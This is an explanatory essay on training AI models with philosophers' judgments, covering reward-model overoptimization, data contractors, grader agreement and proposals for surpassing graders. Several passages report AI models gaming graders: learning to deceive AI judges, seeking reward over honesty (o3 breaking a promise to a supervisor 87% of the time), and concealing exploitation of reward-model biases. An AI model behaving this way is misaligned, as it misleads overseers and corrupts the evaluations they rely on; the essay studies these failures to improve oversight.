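If the other half of the variation were random error instead of taste, the winner's insight would also rise by only 1.8 standard deviations. But a model can learn to satisfy a taste, because the same features earn extra points in answer after answer, while the answers that random error favors have nothing in common that it could learn.

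Training can turn graders' slight preference into a model's strong habit. Suppose that when two answers differ only in that one contains a fashionable phrase, graders choose that one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the phrase then adds ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405 to an answer's score. Aouad and colleagues use an idealized version of training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If β is 10, the odds that an answer contains the phrase rise by a factor of e^4.05, or about 58. A phrase that appeared in 5% of the model's answers would then appear in about 75%.

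### When more optimization makes answers worse

In this simple model, choosing from more answers always helps. When the spreads are equal, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average in insight, compared with 1.8 for the highest-scoring of 100. In practice, pushing harder for a high score can eventually make answers worse.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human graders, which let them calculate the "true" score of any answer. They trained other reward models on its choices, then optimized answers to score well on those models. According to Aouad and colleagues, the true score at first rose with the square root of a measure of how far the answers had moved from the model's original ones, then stalled or fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with training methods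 that don't use a separate reward model.

One possible reason is that insight and taste trade off, since a paragraph that mentions five fashionable authors has less room for its argument. In the last row of the table, this tradeoff is just strong enough to cancel the whole gain in insight. If it were any stronger, choosing the highest-scoring answer would reduce insight. Reward models also tend to be less accurate on answers unlike those they were trained on, and heavy optimization produces such answers.

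Aouad and colleagues recommend limiting a model's distance from its starting point to an amount proportional to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Philosophers' comparisons are expensive, so a developer following this advice would have to stop training fairly early. But the advice addresses errors from having too few comparisons, not the taste that philosophers share.

Checking the results with a better judge may not reveal the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers used a strong AI judge as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained with the smaller judges that reasoned before scoring got high scores from the strong judge because they had learned to write answers that deceived it and other AI judges. A second panel of philosophers with the same education as the first might be just as easy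 to mislead.

### Models that side with their grader

A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as the developer intends whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

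To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Other pairs of copies were trained on documents about graders and OpenAI's leadership. If both copies in a pair used the style that graders preferred in their documents, that version favored graders. Later versions favored graders more than earlier ones did on average across 14 tests, though the trend was weak or uncertain in some of them. Their preferences between users and OpenAI's leadership changed much less.

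The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also describes a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after reading that graders reward finishing the task | Broke its promise after reading that graders reward honesty |
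|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when it had read that honesty was rewarded, and much less honest when it had read that honesty was not.

These were programming tasks with automatic graders, and the same training might not have this effect on essays. But a model that did seek reward from philosophers could, for example, have already learned from their publications and survey results that most accept moral realism, and argue for realism before receiving any ratings. A developer could adapt the experiment by having one copy of the model read that graders favor realism and users favor anti-realism, and having another read the reverse. If each copy's conclusions matched the graders' reported view, those conclusions would be poor evidence about morality.

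Asking a model whether it exploits its graders' biases might not work. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits reward models' biases and conceals this. Other researchers can practice on it.

### Training models on a field's approval

Some researchers now train models to predict what a community will value, and use the predictions as rewards. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a judge model learns to predict which of two papers received many more citations, and then serves as the reward model for another model that proposes research ideas. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and year, so the judge can't score well just by favoring popular fields or older papers. It could still score well by recognizing which topics within a field were fashionable that year.

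Readers' approval is also hard to predict for new work. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' preferences between stories. When people compared newly generated stories, the models disagreed with their choices about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A reward model trained on philosophers' ratings could learn to reward several cues that have little to do with insight. A developer can test for each cue by changing it while keeping the argument the same.

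| Cue | Why philosophers might favor it | How it would show in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Current vocabulary, such as "grounding" for one fact's obtaining because of another | It suggests familiarity with recent work | The score falls when the same argument appears in plain words |
| Favored authors, such as David Lewis | Their names lend credibility | The score falls when the essay credits the same idea to an obscure philosopher |
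| House style, such as numbered premises and brisk replies to objections | It resembles a journal article | The score falls when the same argument appears as a dialogue |
| Popular positions | Many graders share the conclusion | Matched arguments for the opposite conclusion score lower |

Changing one cue at a time could miss cues that work together. An essay might need both the vocabulary and the numbered premises to pass as professional work, so the developer should also test combinations.

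### Fashion may go with insight

Fashion and insight may be positively correlated. Philosophers may have adopted a term because it marks a useful distinction, and they may cite Lewis because his arguments are good. In the table, a correlation of 0.5 raises the gain in insight from 1.1 to 1.9 standard deviations, even though taste varies twice as much as insight.

Egashira and colleagues' results partly support the optimist, since rewarding phrases that went with better answers did not make performance collapse. But the models still stalled well below the level they could have reached. Wang and colleagues' model was quicker to exploit features that were common in good answers, so a model trained on philosophers' judgments may first learn the fashions that often accompany insight.

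The correlation may also weaken during training. A philosopher who uses "grounding" correctly has usually read some of the debate about it, so the word is a sign of knowledge. But a language model can add the word to any essay, and once every essay contains it, graders can no longer use it to tell good essays from bad ones.

A developer can check whether fashion remains a useful sign of quality during training by counting fallacies and misquotations in the model's essays. Suppose that before training, 30% of its fashionable essays and 50% of its plain ones contain such a mistake. If the figures are 45% and 50% halfway through training, fashion has become a much weaker sign of quality, and a reward model that relies on it needs new ratings.

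### Checks for learned fashion

A developer could test whether a reward model favors fashionable philosophy by having it score papers from each decade since the 1920s, with dates, names and old-fashioned spelling removed. The papers would be little-known, because the model might recognize famous ones. Higher scores for recent papers could reflect either progress or fashion. To help tell these apart, philosophers could rewrite the old papers in current vocabulary and the recent ones in older vocabulary without changing the arguments. Any change in the scores would come mostly from the wording.

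The developer could also test the reward model on papers that journals rejected before they became influential. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that trains an AI reviewer to predict citations, used 2,365 papers that were rejected and later published, 211 of which became highly cited. A similar set of philosophy papers would show whether the model repeats referees' past mistakes. It would test insight less well, because citations also depend on fashion.

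A more direct test would check how the reward model scores carefully reasoned but unfashionable arguments. Philosophers would write fashionable and unfashionable versions of each essay, both with and without a planted fallacy. If the fallacy lowers the model's score by 0.8 points and being unfashionable lowers it by 1.2, a fashionable essay with the fallacy would score 0.4 points higher than an unfashionable one without it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model would then predict that graders prefer the fallacious essay 60% of the time. *BiasReducer* uses an existing test of this kind for general questions, in which the better answer always has the plainer style.

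Graders from other traditions could check the model's progress during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a version with AI judges. Every 20 training steps, both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different family of models score the model's answers. If the training judge's scores climb while the outside judge's don't, the model is probably learning to match the training judge's preferences. The check still works if the outside judge is always harsher by the same amount, because only a widening gap between the two judges' scores signals a problem.

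A developer that trains a model on analytic philosophers' ratings could ask specialists in continental or Indian philosophy to grade a sample of the model's essays at each stage. If the gap between the two groups' grades widened, the model might be learning analytic fashions, or the outside graders might be missing real improvements. The developer could count how many planted mistakes the model catches to help decide between these explanations. But comparing the grades wouldn't reveal a taste that both groups share.

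## Philosophers employed to write and grade AI training data

AI laboratories already buy philosophers' judgments, often through data companies that recruit contractors to write and grade training data. Most of the public information about this work comes from the companies' job advertisements, which list the tasks and the pay offered, but not what contractors actually earn or how good their work is.

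### Tasks and pay

Mercor's *Philosophy PhD* advertisement is for people who write multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and nine wrong ones that could mislead an expert. They also supply a worked solution, one to five academic references and a difficulty rating. Mercor's *PhD Student / Graduate* advertisement is for people who write prompts and revise a model's answers, which an AI laboratory then uses as examples for its next model to imitate.

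Other companies want philosophers for different tasks. Invisible's *Philosophy Specialist* questions models about subjects such as moral theory and free will and records every failure, a practice known as red-teaming. micro1's *Philosophy Expert* annotates texts, gives feedback and writes prompts. Handshake's *Philosophy Expert* (2026) evaluates what models write. Aligned, another recruiter, advertises flexible projects for philosophers with PhDs.

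| Company | Main task | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Writing and checking hard questions | $25–60 |
| Mercor | Writing prompts and revising answers | $40–45 |
| Invisible | Finding a model's failures | $8–65 |
| micro1 | Annotation, feedback and prompts | $30–75 |
| Aligned | Various projects | $40–60 |
| Handshake | Evaluating AI-generated content | Not stated |

Philosophers writing multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer can't ask whether moral realism is true. They could ask which premise of a certain argument a moral realist would reject, or whether a conclusion follows. Answering these questions takes useful skills, but a model could have them and still have no insight into open philosophical questions.

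The reference answers may also repeat mistakes from the literature. A contractor writing a question about a man who looks at a real barn among convincing fakes would mark the textbook verdict, that he doesn't know it is a barn, as correct. But the specialists whom Horvath and Wiegmann tested tended to reject that verdict in similar cases.

Pay can also affect quality. A job board lists Mercor's *Philosophy Assessment Specialist* role at $42.50 per task. A philosopher who finishes a question in an hour earns $42.50 an hour, while one who spends three hours making the wrong answers subtle earns about $14 an hour.

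Grading is quicker than writing. Cooper and colleagues typically needed 5 to 15 minutes to read a short philosophical text and score a critique of it. At 10 minutes each and $45 an hour, three ratings for each of 1,000 critiques would take 500 hours and cost $22,500, plus the data company's fee. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, so money probably doesn't limit the quality of philosophers' ratings.

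Companies screen contractors. An AI interviews applicants to Mercor, and staff then review the interviews, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor also offers a paid course of three to five hours on writing rubrics, though its *Rubric Academy Fellowship* page stresses that it doesn't prescribe how experts should work. AI interviews could introduce another error that contractors share if the interviewer prefers people who reason or talk like a language model.

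Nobody seems to know how many philosophers do this work. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, but that figure covers every profession. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) complains that press stories about philosophers leaving for AI companies give no figures. Kagan also questions these stories in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*.

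AI labs employ some philosophers directly. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) names four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, and says the list is incomplete. These jobs are very different from hourly grading, but a staff philosopher who helped write graders' instructions could influence thousands of ratings.

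### From a prompt to a label

Published datasets show more clearly what happens to a single item, although commercial projects may work differently. An item might involve a user who has promised to keep quiet about a colleague's affair. The colleague's husband, a friend of the user, asks whether anything is going on, and the user must decide what to say.

A philosopher writes a rubric for grading answers. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. Each criterion covers one point, such as whether the answer mentions a promise made in the case. A second expert then reviews the rubric to reduce the influence of the first expert's views.

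Suppose the first philosopher includes the criterion "advises the user to tell the truth" and the second deletes it. The finished rubric would contain no sign that they disagreed. Mercor's contractors have to justify any edits they make when checking questions, so the company would have a record of a similar change, but a laboratory that received only the finished version would not.

Next, a model answers the question and three graders apply the rubric. Two pass the answer and one fails it, so the label is "pass". *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's moral judgments with those of language models, uses this kind of majority label. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and any majority verdict became the reference. The study treats the label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. Its annotators also selected reasons for their verdicts,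 so researchers can see when two people agree for different reasons, but a reward model trained only on the labels gets no information about those reasons.

If 70% of philosophers would pass an answer, three chosen at random will all agree only 37% of the time. About 22% of the time, at least two of the three will fail it, so the majority label will be "fail". Keeping all three verdicts requires no extra grading and lets the developer give split decisions less weight. A developer who keeps only the majority label trains the reward model on split decisions as if they were unanimous.

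Cooper and colleagues keep more of the disagreement. When their graders' scores differ widely, they discuss why. A grader who has overlooked something can add a new rating and explain the change, but the original rating stays in the dataset. However, Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 original ratings, so the dataset largely reflects one person's judgment.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI judges. This takes little effort, but it can only find mistakes that the AI judges don't share. If a grader made 100 mistakes and the AI made 40 of the same ones, reviewing every disagreement would uncover at most 60, and the 40 shared mistakes would make the AI look more accurate than it was.

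Models may soon write many of the rubrics. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to write rubrics for MoReBench's cases and found that leading models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. Smaller models' rubrics covered 81% to 86%, although their answers to the cases had scored only 53% to 58% on the philosophers' rubrics. The smaller models could apparently identify most of the considerations but didn't include them all in their answers, which may be sensible, since someone asking about a friend's marriage doesn't necessarily want 23 considerations.

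An AI judge assessed which considerations each model covered, and a model could raise its coverage by listing as many as possible. The result is therefore better evidence that models can list considerations than that they can identify which ones matter.

### Auditing expert-written questions

Review by other experts doesn't catch every mistake. Specialists in many subjects, including philosophy, wrote the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam to test AI models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck the questions with help from several models. They passed 668 questions (27%) unchanged, corrected 1,143 (46%) and classed 689 (28%) as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation, not the question or answer.

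Among the questions that didn't pass unchanged, the auditors were uncertain about the answers far more often in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics. They judged 60% of the mathematics answers right and 37% wrong. In the humanities and social sciences, they judged fewer than 30% right and were uncertain about roughly two thirds to three quarters.

This doesn't mean that most of the philosophy answers were wrong. The auditors attempted corrections only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could check answers reliably. They put doubtful questions from other fields in the uncertain group, along with any that experts couldn't agree on. They also didn't report philosophy separately from the rest of the humanities and social sciences.

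GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the question or the answer. The model had been losing marks for right answers under the old answer key. If the philosophy questions contain similar mistakes, models are still losing marks for them.

Selecting hard questions increases the share with wrong official answers. The exam's organizers kept questions that leading models had failed, and a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The organizers would keep all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to 21%. In philosophy, the filter would also tend to keep questions on which the model holds a respectable view that the question's author rejects.

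### Philosophers' judgments of AI philosophy

In an early test, published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of them by the model. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. AI Data & Analytics Network's *AI Impersonates Philosopher in New Study* therefore exaggerated in calling the model's answers indistinguishable from Dennett's. The test measured how well the model imitated Dennett, not whether its answers were good.

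In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues had philosophy students and scholars in China rate the quality of answers on a scale of 1 to 5 each year from 2023 to 2025. The raters did not know which answers came from a model and which from 11 philosophy professors. The study began with 16 raters, only a few of them professors, and some later dropped out.

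| Year | Model | Average for the model | Average for the professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six criteria, including originality (3.8 against 3.6). But in interviews, the same raters said AI lacked originality and depth. One called it a master of "philosophy soup", writing that soothes readers and leaves its starting framework unquestioned.

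Perhaps the raters were prejudiced against AI and the blind test corrected for it. But fluent writing may have raised all of the model's scores, since its lead was largest in coherence (0.7 points) and smallest in originality (0.2). The professors also may not have tried very hard, since participants received only 40 yuan a year, about $6. The averages don't measure how closely the raters agreed.

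Readers can sometimes recognize AI writing even when its source is hidden. Cooper and colleagues concealed where each critique came from, but found it was often obvious when a model had written one. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants did better than chance at telling whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice, but were right less than 75% of the time. A grader who dislikes AI writing could therefore penalize much of it even in a blind test.

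*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) has the best figures on agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for counterexamples to definitions such as "A game is an activity done for fun." Drucker (a philosopher), Mahowald (a linguist), and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of its counterexamples.

All five raters accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun but is still playing a game. They disagreed about a counterexample to defining "accusing someone" as saying that they did something wrong. In it, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three thought the counterexample worked, one thought the mother really was accusing the child, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

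Kappa for the ten pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 and averaged about 0.27. That is somewhat higher than the average of 0.17 for journal referees in other fields, but still low for such a narrow question. By the Spearman–Brown formula, pooling all five raters would give a reliability of about 0.65. Because there were so few raters, and one was a linguist, these figures are only a rough guide to the reliability of professional philosophers.

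Opus 4.5 also judged the 60 counterexamples and accepted 60% of them, while the human raters accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the model accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it. A developer who used the model in place of philosophers would reward many counterexamples that philosophers think fail, and in the programming experiments described earlier, accepting bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones.

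Lawyers seem to agree more than philosophers do about AI answers. In a study described by the University of Copenhagen (2026), 16 US law professors wrote answers to students' questions about contracts and made 2,918 anonymous comparisons between professors' answers and models'. They preferred the models' answers 75% of the time, and this preference was consistent across professors. The researchers attribute this to shared professional standards. Contract law has more settled answers than most of philosophy, but the professors could also have agreed because they all like clear, thorough prose.

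Philosophers will soon have judged AI essays on a larger scale in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, organized by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and at least ten other philosophers. The essays must be mainly AI-generated, so the judges know they are reading AI writing and have no human essays for comparison. If the organizers published each judge's scores separately, the scores would still be rare evidence of how far leading philosophers agree about philosophical writing.

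*Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude mostly wrote, according to Goldstein in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so the journal's decision was partly a judgment of Goldstein's work.

### Who takes the work

The philosophers who grade AI answers are unlikely to be typical of the profession. Leiter Reports notes that there are far more philosophy PhDs than academic jobs, and people without secure posts have the most reason to accept hourly work. The journalists in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* and in a Nieman Lab report mostly took similar work to supplement or replace a shrinking income. Philosophers without permanent jobs may judge arguments as well as professors, but they are probably younger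 on average, and some views vary with age.

Other philosophers refuse this work on principle. In a message to a philosophy mailing list titled *AI peculiar practices... Ethical dilemmas for philosophers*, Athanasopoulos (2025) described an offer of $118 for each problem and solution. Athanasopoulos turned it down because of the exploitation of workers in poorer countries and AI's effect on the climate, and urged others not to cooperate.

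Refusals like this could change the answers that models learn to give about ethics. Suppose 30% of moral philosophers believe that people have strong duties not to benefit from exploitation. If 40% of them refuse grading work, compared with 10% of other moral philosophers, their share falls to 22% among those who accept, and the developer would see only that group.

Recruiters' rules narrow the pool further. Handshake wants people who have published on moral philosophy in at least one of ten journals, including *Mind* and *The Philosophical Review*. This ensures they can write a competent paper, but it also means every grader has satisfied the referees and editors of at least one of these journals. Any fashion the journals share will probably be more common among the graders than among philosophers in general. micro1 pays $100 for referrals, which may bring in people from the same few doctoral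 programs that supply much of the profession.

Handshake says most of its contributors work 5 to 20 hours a week on an active project. Someone who works 20 hours produces about four times as many ratings as someone who works five, and so has about four times the influence if the developer counts every rating equally.

### Graders who use AI

A developer who pays for a philosopher's judgment may get a language model's instead. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes a doctoral student whose paper was rejected by a well-known philosophy journal. One of the two referee reports was detailed and fairly positive. The student later concluded that an AI had written it, based on its style and the results of AI detectors, which the student admitted are not very reliable. A commenter was 95% sure of having received a similar report.

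Nobody has measured how common this is in philosophy. Daily Nous cites a 2024 estimate that language models wrote 7% to 17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science papers. The publisher Elsevier bans reviewers from using AI even to polish their reports, while Taylor & Francis, another publisher, allows them to use it to improve the language.

AI reports on papers may be too lenient. Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rough draft that ignored a major body of literature. The model missed the omission, listed some trivial problems and rated the paper publishable after minor revisions. This is one anecdote, and newer models have since surpassed Opus 4.6, but it fits Drucker and Mahowald's finding that Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did.

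Paid graders have at least as much temptation as referees to let an AI do their work, especially if they earn a fixed amount per task. The resulting ratings could even look more reliable than honest ones. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, two human raters agreed on a counterexample about 68% of the time. If half of a large panel of similar raters secretly copied Opus 4.5's verdicts, two raters would agree about 74% of the time, because the copiers would always agree with each other. The panel's acceptance rate would also rise from 32% to 46%.

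A developer can check whether graders are copying a model's judgments by including items that current models get wrong. For example, Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of Cooper and colleagues' mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia at 0.9, while the human graders rated it at 0.1 or less. A grader who also gave it 0.9 might have made an honest mistake, but one who repeated a model's mistakes on ten such items would probably be copying. The developer would need new items whenever a better model came out.

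## Whether AI can be trained past its graders' own level

In Meng and colleagues' blind test, GPT-4.5 already scored higher than philosophy professors. If developers want models that do better philosophy than any person, people will have to grade work they couldn't have written themselves. Several writers have proposed ways for imperfect graders to train models that are better at philosophy than they are.

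### The escalating ladder

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organization Forethought, proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade a first generation of AIs.
2. The developer uses the grades to improve those AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

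At each step, the graders have to recognize philosophy that is a little better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can do this. It is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work than to match it.

Graders are supposed to reward competence rather than agreement, so a utilitarian should give a skillful defense of Kant's ethics a high grade. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions so bad that the reasoning must have gone wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. This exception could make grades depend on philosophical fashion again, because philosophers disagree about which conclusions are that bad. A British idealist in 1900 might have included materialism, while many philosophers today might include idealism. Even without the exception, the rule works only if graders can ignore whether they agree with a conclusion.

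Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might never lead to the truth, because the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, the ladder would produce increasingly skillful defenders of both views, and their grades would give us no reason to believe either view.

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that enough competence reveals the truth, as competence in biology lets people see that evolution happened. But biologists have fossils and DNA, while philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much. The verification principle is a better precedent. Philosophers mostly abandoned it after critics found problems that its defenders couldn't fix. This suggests that highly competent AIs might agree about which theories fail long before they agree about which one is right.

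Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if AIs fell short, they would probably get closer than humans would.

### Recognizing good philosophy and producing it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 works. Philosophy is sometimes like this. Frege spent years on his logical system without noticing that it led to a contradiction, but he saw the problem as soon as Russell wrote to him about it.

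A commenter on Forethought's website doubts that this is true of philosophy in general. One reason for doubt is that a grader can't judge whether an argument succeeds without knowing whether there is a good objection to it and whether there is a good reply to that objection, and finding these is a large part of producing philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, suggests in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that a proof can end a mathematical debate, but there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that would settle every philosophical one. A grader who stops thinking after the objection and one who stops after the reply could give the same essay opposite grades.

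The evidence is mixed even for narrow questions. Drucker and Mahowald's raters often disagreed about whether a counterexample worked. Important new ideas may be even harder to recognize. Discussion of Frege, for example, peaked more than 50 years after his death. If people spot contradictions more reliably than important ideas, the ladder would train AIs to avoid mistakes better than it would train them to be original.

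Dai thinks philosophers often fail to recognize good philosophy, and gives their support for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as an example. Most decision theorists favor taking both boxes, so if Dai is right, a ladder that started with specialists would start with a mistake. But Dai may be the one who is wrong, and the developer can't find out without solving Newcomb's problem.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators used to do very badly. Anyone could see that a hand had six fingers, so developers knew whether they were fixing the problem. Bad philosophy is harder to spot, and Dai worries that if AIs seemed to get better at philosophy without really improving, people would start to trust them and could be hard to talk out of that trust. On Forethought's podcast, the researcher Fin Moorhouse was also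 skeptical that AIs could grade their successors as well as the ladder requires.

### Students who surpass their teachers

Fallible judges seem able to train people who surpass them. Graduate supervisors misjudge drafts and follow intellectual fashions, yet some of their students become better philosophers than they are.

A machine learning model can likewise become more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's errors are random, as the experiments with randomly reversed rewards showed. This is because the correct rewards follow a pattern the model can learn, while the random errors don't.

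But besides getting grades, a philosophy student hears the supervisor's reasons, argues back, reads people the supervisor dislikes and can change supervisors. The students at Princeton, Yale and Columbia who preferred scientific kinds of philosophy could resist their humanistic professors. If those professors had been grading a language model, training would have pushed it toward humanistic philosophy, however good the arguments it produced against that approach.

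Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing in ways that affect how one later does both. A reward model imitates only the evaluation, as the graders did it when they gave their ratings. Reading a brilliant thesis may change a supervisor's standards, but a reward model's standards stay the same until the developer collects new ratings. Dai doubts that machine learning can easily capture the other two parts, because there are few examples of people proposing major new ideas and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's mind.

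This may underestimate language models. Their training data includes more philosophy than any student has read, and they can raise and answer objections before giving a final answer. A developer could also make the training more like graduate school by having philosophers read the best AI arguments, discuss them and then grade again. But the reward would still reinforce independent thinking only when the graders approved of the result.

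### How an error moves up the ladder

In the earlier example, graders' slight preference for a fashionable phrase raised the share of answers containing it from 5% to about 75%. If the AIs trained this way then grade the next generation with the same slight preference, and that generation starts out writing as they do, the odds of an answer containing the phrase rise by the same factor of about 58, from 3 to 1 to about 175 to 1. More than 99% of the new answers then contain the phrase, even though the preference is no stronger than before.

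Having each generation of AI grade the next can also turn random errors into shared ones. Many of the graders' quirks cancel out when 100 philosophers grade an essay, but 100 copies of one AI all have the same quirks, so they count as little more than one grader. An accident in that AI's training could affect every generation after it.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs as graders and trusting them where they agree. This would help with errors that only one of them picks up by accident, but less with errors that philosophers share, since all of the AIs would have learned from the same philosophers.

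An early error doesn't have to persist, because later generations of AIs might correct it. Suppose the first AIs are wrong on 40% of questions, and each new generation gets wrong 5% of the questions its graders got right. The tenth generation after the first will be wrong on 21% of questions if each generation also corrects 20% of its graders' errors, but on 56% if each corrects just 2%.

Training could easily keep the correction rate low. An AI that denies a premise all its graders find obvious will look mistaken and get a worse grade than one that accepts it. Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog discussed a version of this problem on the podcast, in which selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

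### Plausibility as a test

The ladder rewards what graders find plausible. Dai objects that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find any of many incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on where they begin. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers have spent lifetimes refining very different views. So training an AI to give plausible answers provides little assurance that they are true.

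A commenter on Dai's post about hands says an analytic philosopher would call an AI's essay bad philosophy if it imitated Jacques Derrida, a continental philosopher famous for difficult prose. A phenomenologist, who works in the continental tradition, would say the same about an analytic essay. Each philosopher could train an AI to produce work that the other rejects.

Dai suggests training AIs without directly optimizing for plausibility, having an independent reason to expect them to be good at philosophy, and using plausibility only to detect errors.

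Whether plausibility is used as a test or as a training target matters a lot. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a serious flaw and philosophers notice 80% of the flaws. If they only test the model, they will flag 40% of its answers, and the developer will know something is wrong. If the developer instead trains the model to avoid being flagged, it can learn either to write sound answers or to write answers with the kinds of flaws that philosophers miss. If the second is easier, philosophers will stop flagging the model's answers even though many are still flawed.

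A test becomes less reliable if the developer uses it too often to select models. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer discards every model that fails and keeps trying, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 bad models will pass.

Every training method seems to rely on plausibility somewhere, which is a natural reply to Dai. A developer who trains a model to imitate good philosophers has to choose them, and one who rewards consistency has to decide which principles an answer should be consistent with. But this doesn't make the methods equally risky. Choosing 50 philosophers to imitate uses human judgment once, while reinforcement learning can search through millions of answers for ones that exploit weaknesses in that judgment.

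The harder problem for Dai's plan is finding the independent reason to expect competence. Ideally, Dai would like people to understand how philosophy works as well as they understand mathematics or science, but nobody is close to that. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a less demanding reason. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they gained philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, so AIs might too. But intelligence might only make beliefs more consistent, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, and consistent beliefs can still rest on false premises.

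Developers could test how much the starting point matters by building several short ladders. Analytic philosophers would grade the first AIs on one ladder, continental philosophers on another and specialists in Indian philosophy on a third. If the AIs' views moved closer together over several generations, Dai's worry would be less serious. If each ladder only produced a more polished version of its first graders' views, its graders would have little reason to trust the result. Some convergence could come from texts the AIs were all trained on before grading began, so developers would need to compare the AIs' views at the start as well as at the end.

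### Reasoning rules that work elsewhere

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed an independent reason to trust an AI's philosophy, which is that it reasons in ways that work on questions with known answers. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described how developers could write down rules for good reasoning, have AIs follow them, and measure how often the AIs get checkable questions right. One rule is to ask whether you would judge an argument the same way if it favored the other side. Developers would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules can prevent deception. They would then apply the best rules to questions whose answers nobody can check.

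Shulman wants as few rules as possible and wants them simple, because a long enough list could just contain the answers its authors wanted. He also suggests testing the rules on hard questions from the past, such as whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. A philosophical version might ask an AI that had read nothing written after 1900 whether Frege's system was consistent. But there are few such cases, and Shulman notes that large historical questions are too closely connected to provide many independent tests.

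The proposal gives philosophers' tastes much less influence than the ladder does. Its main weakness is that success on checkable questions may not carry over to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the proposal has this weakness but still considers it arguably the most promising plan.

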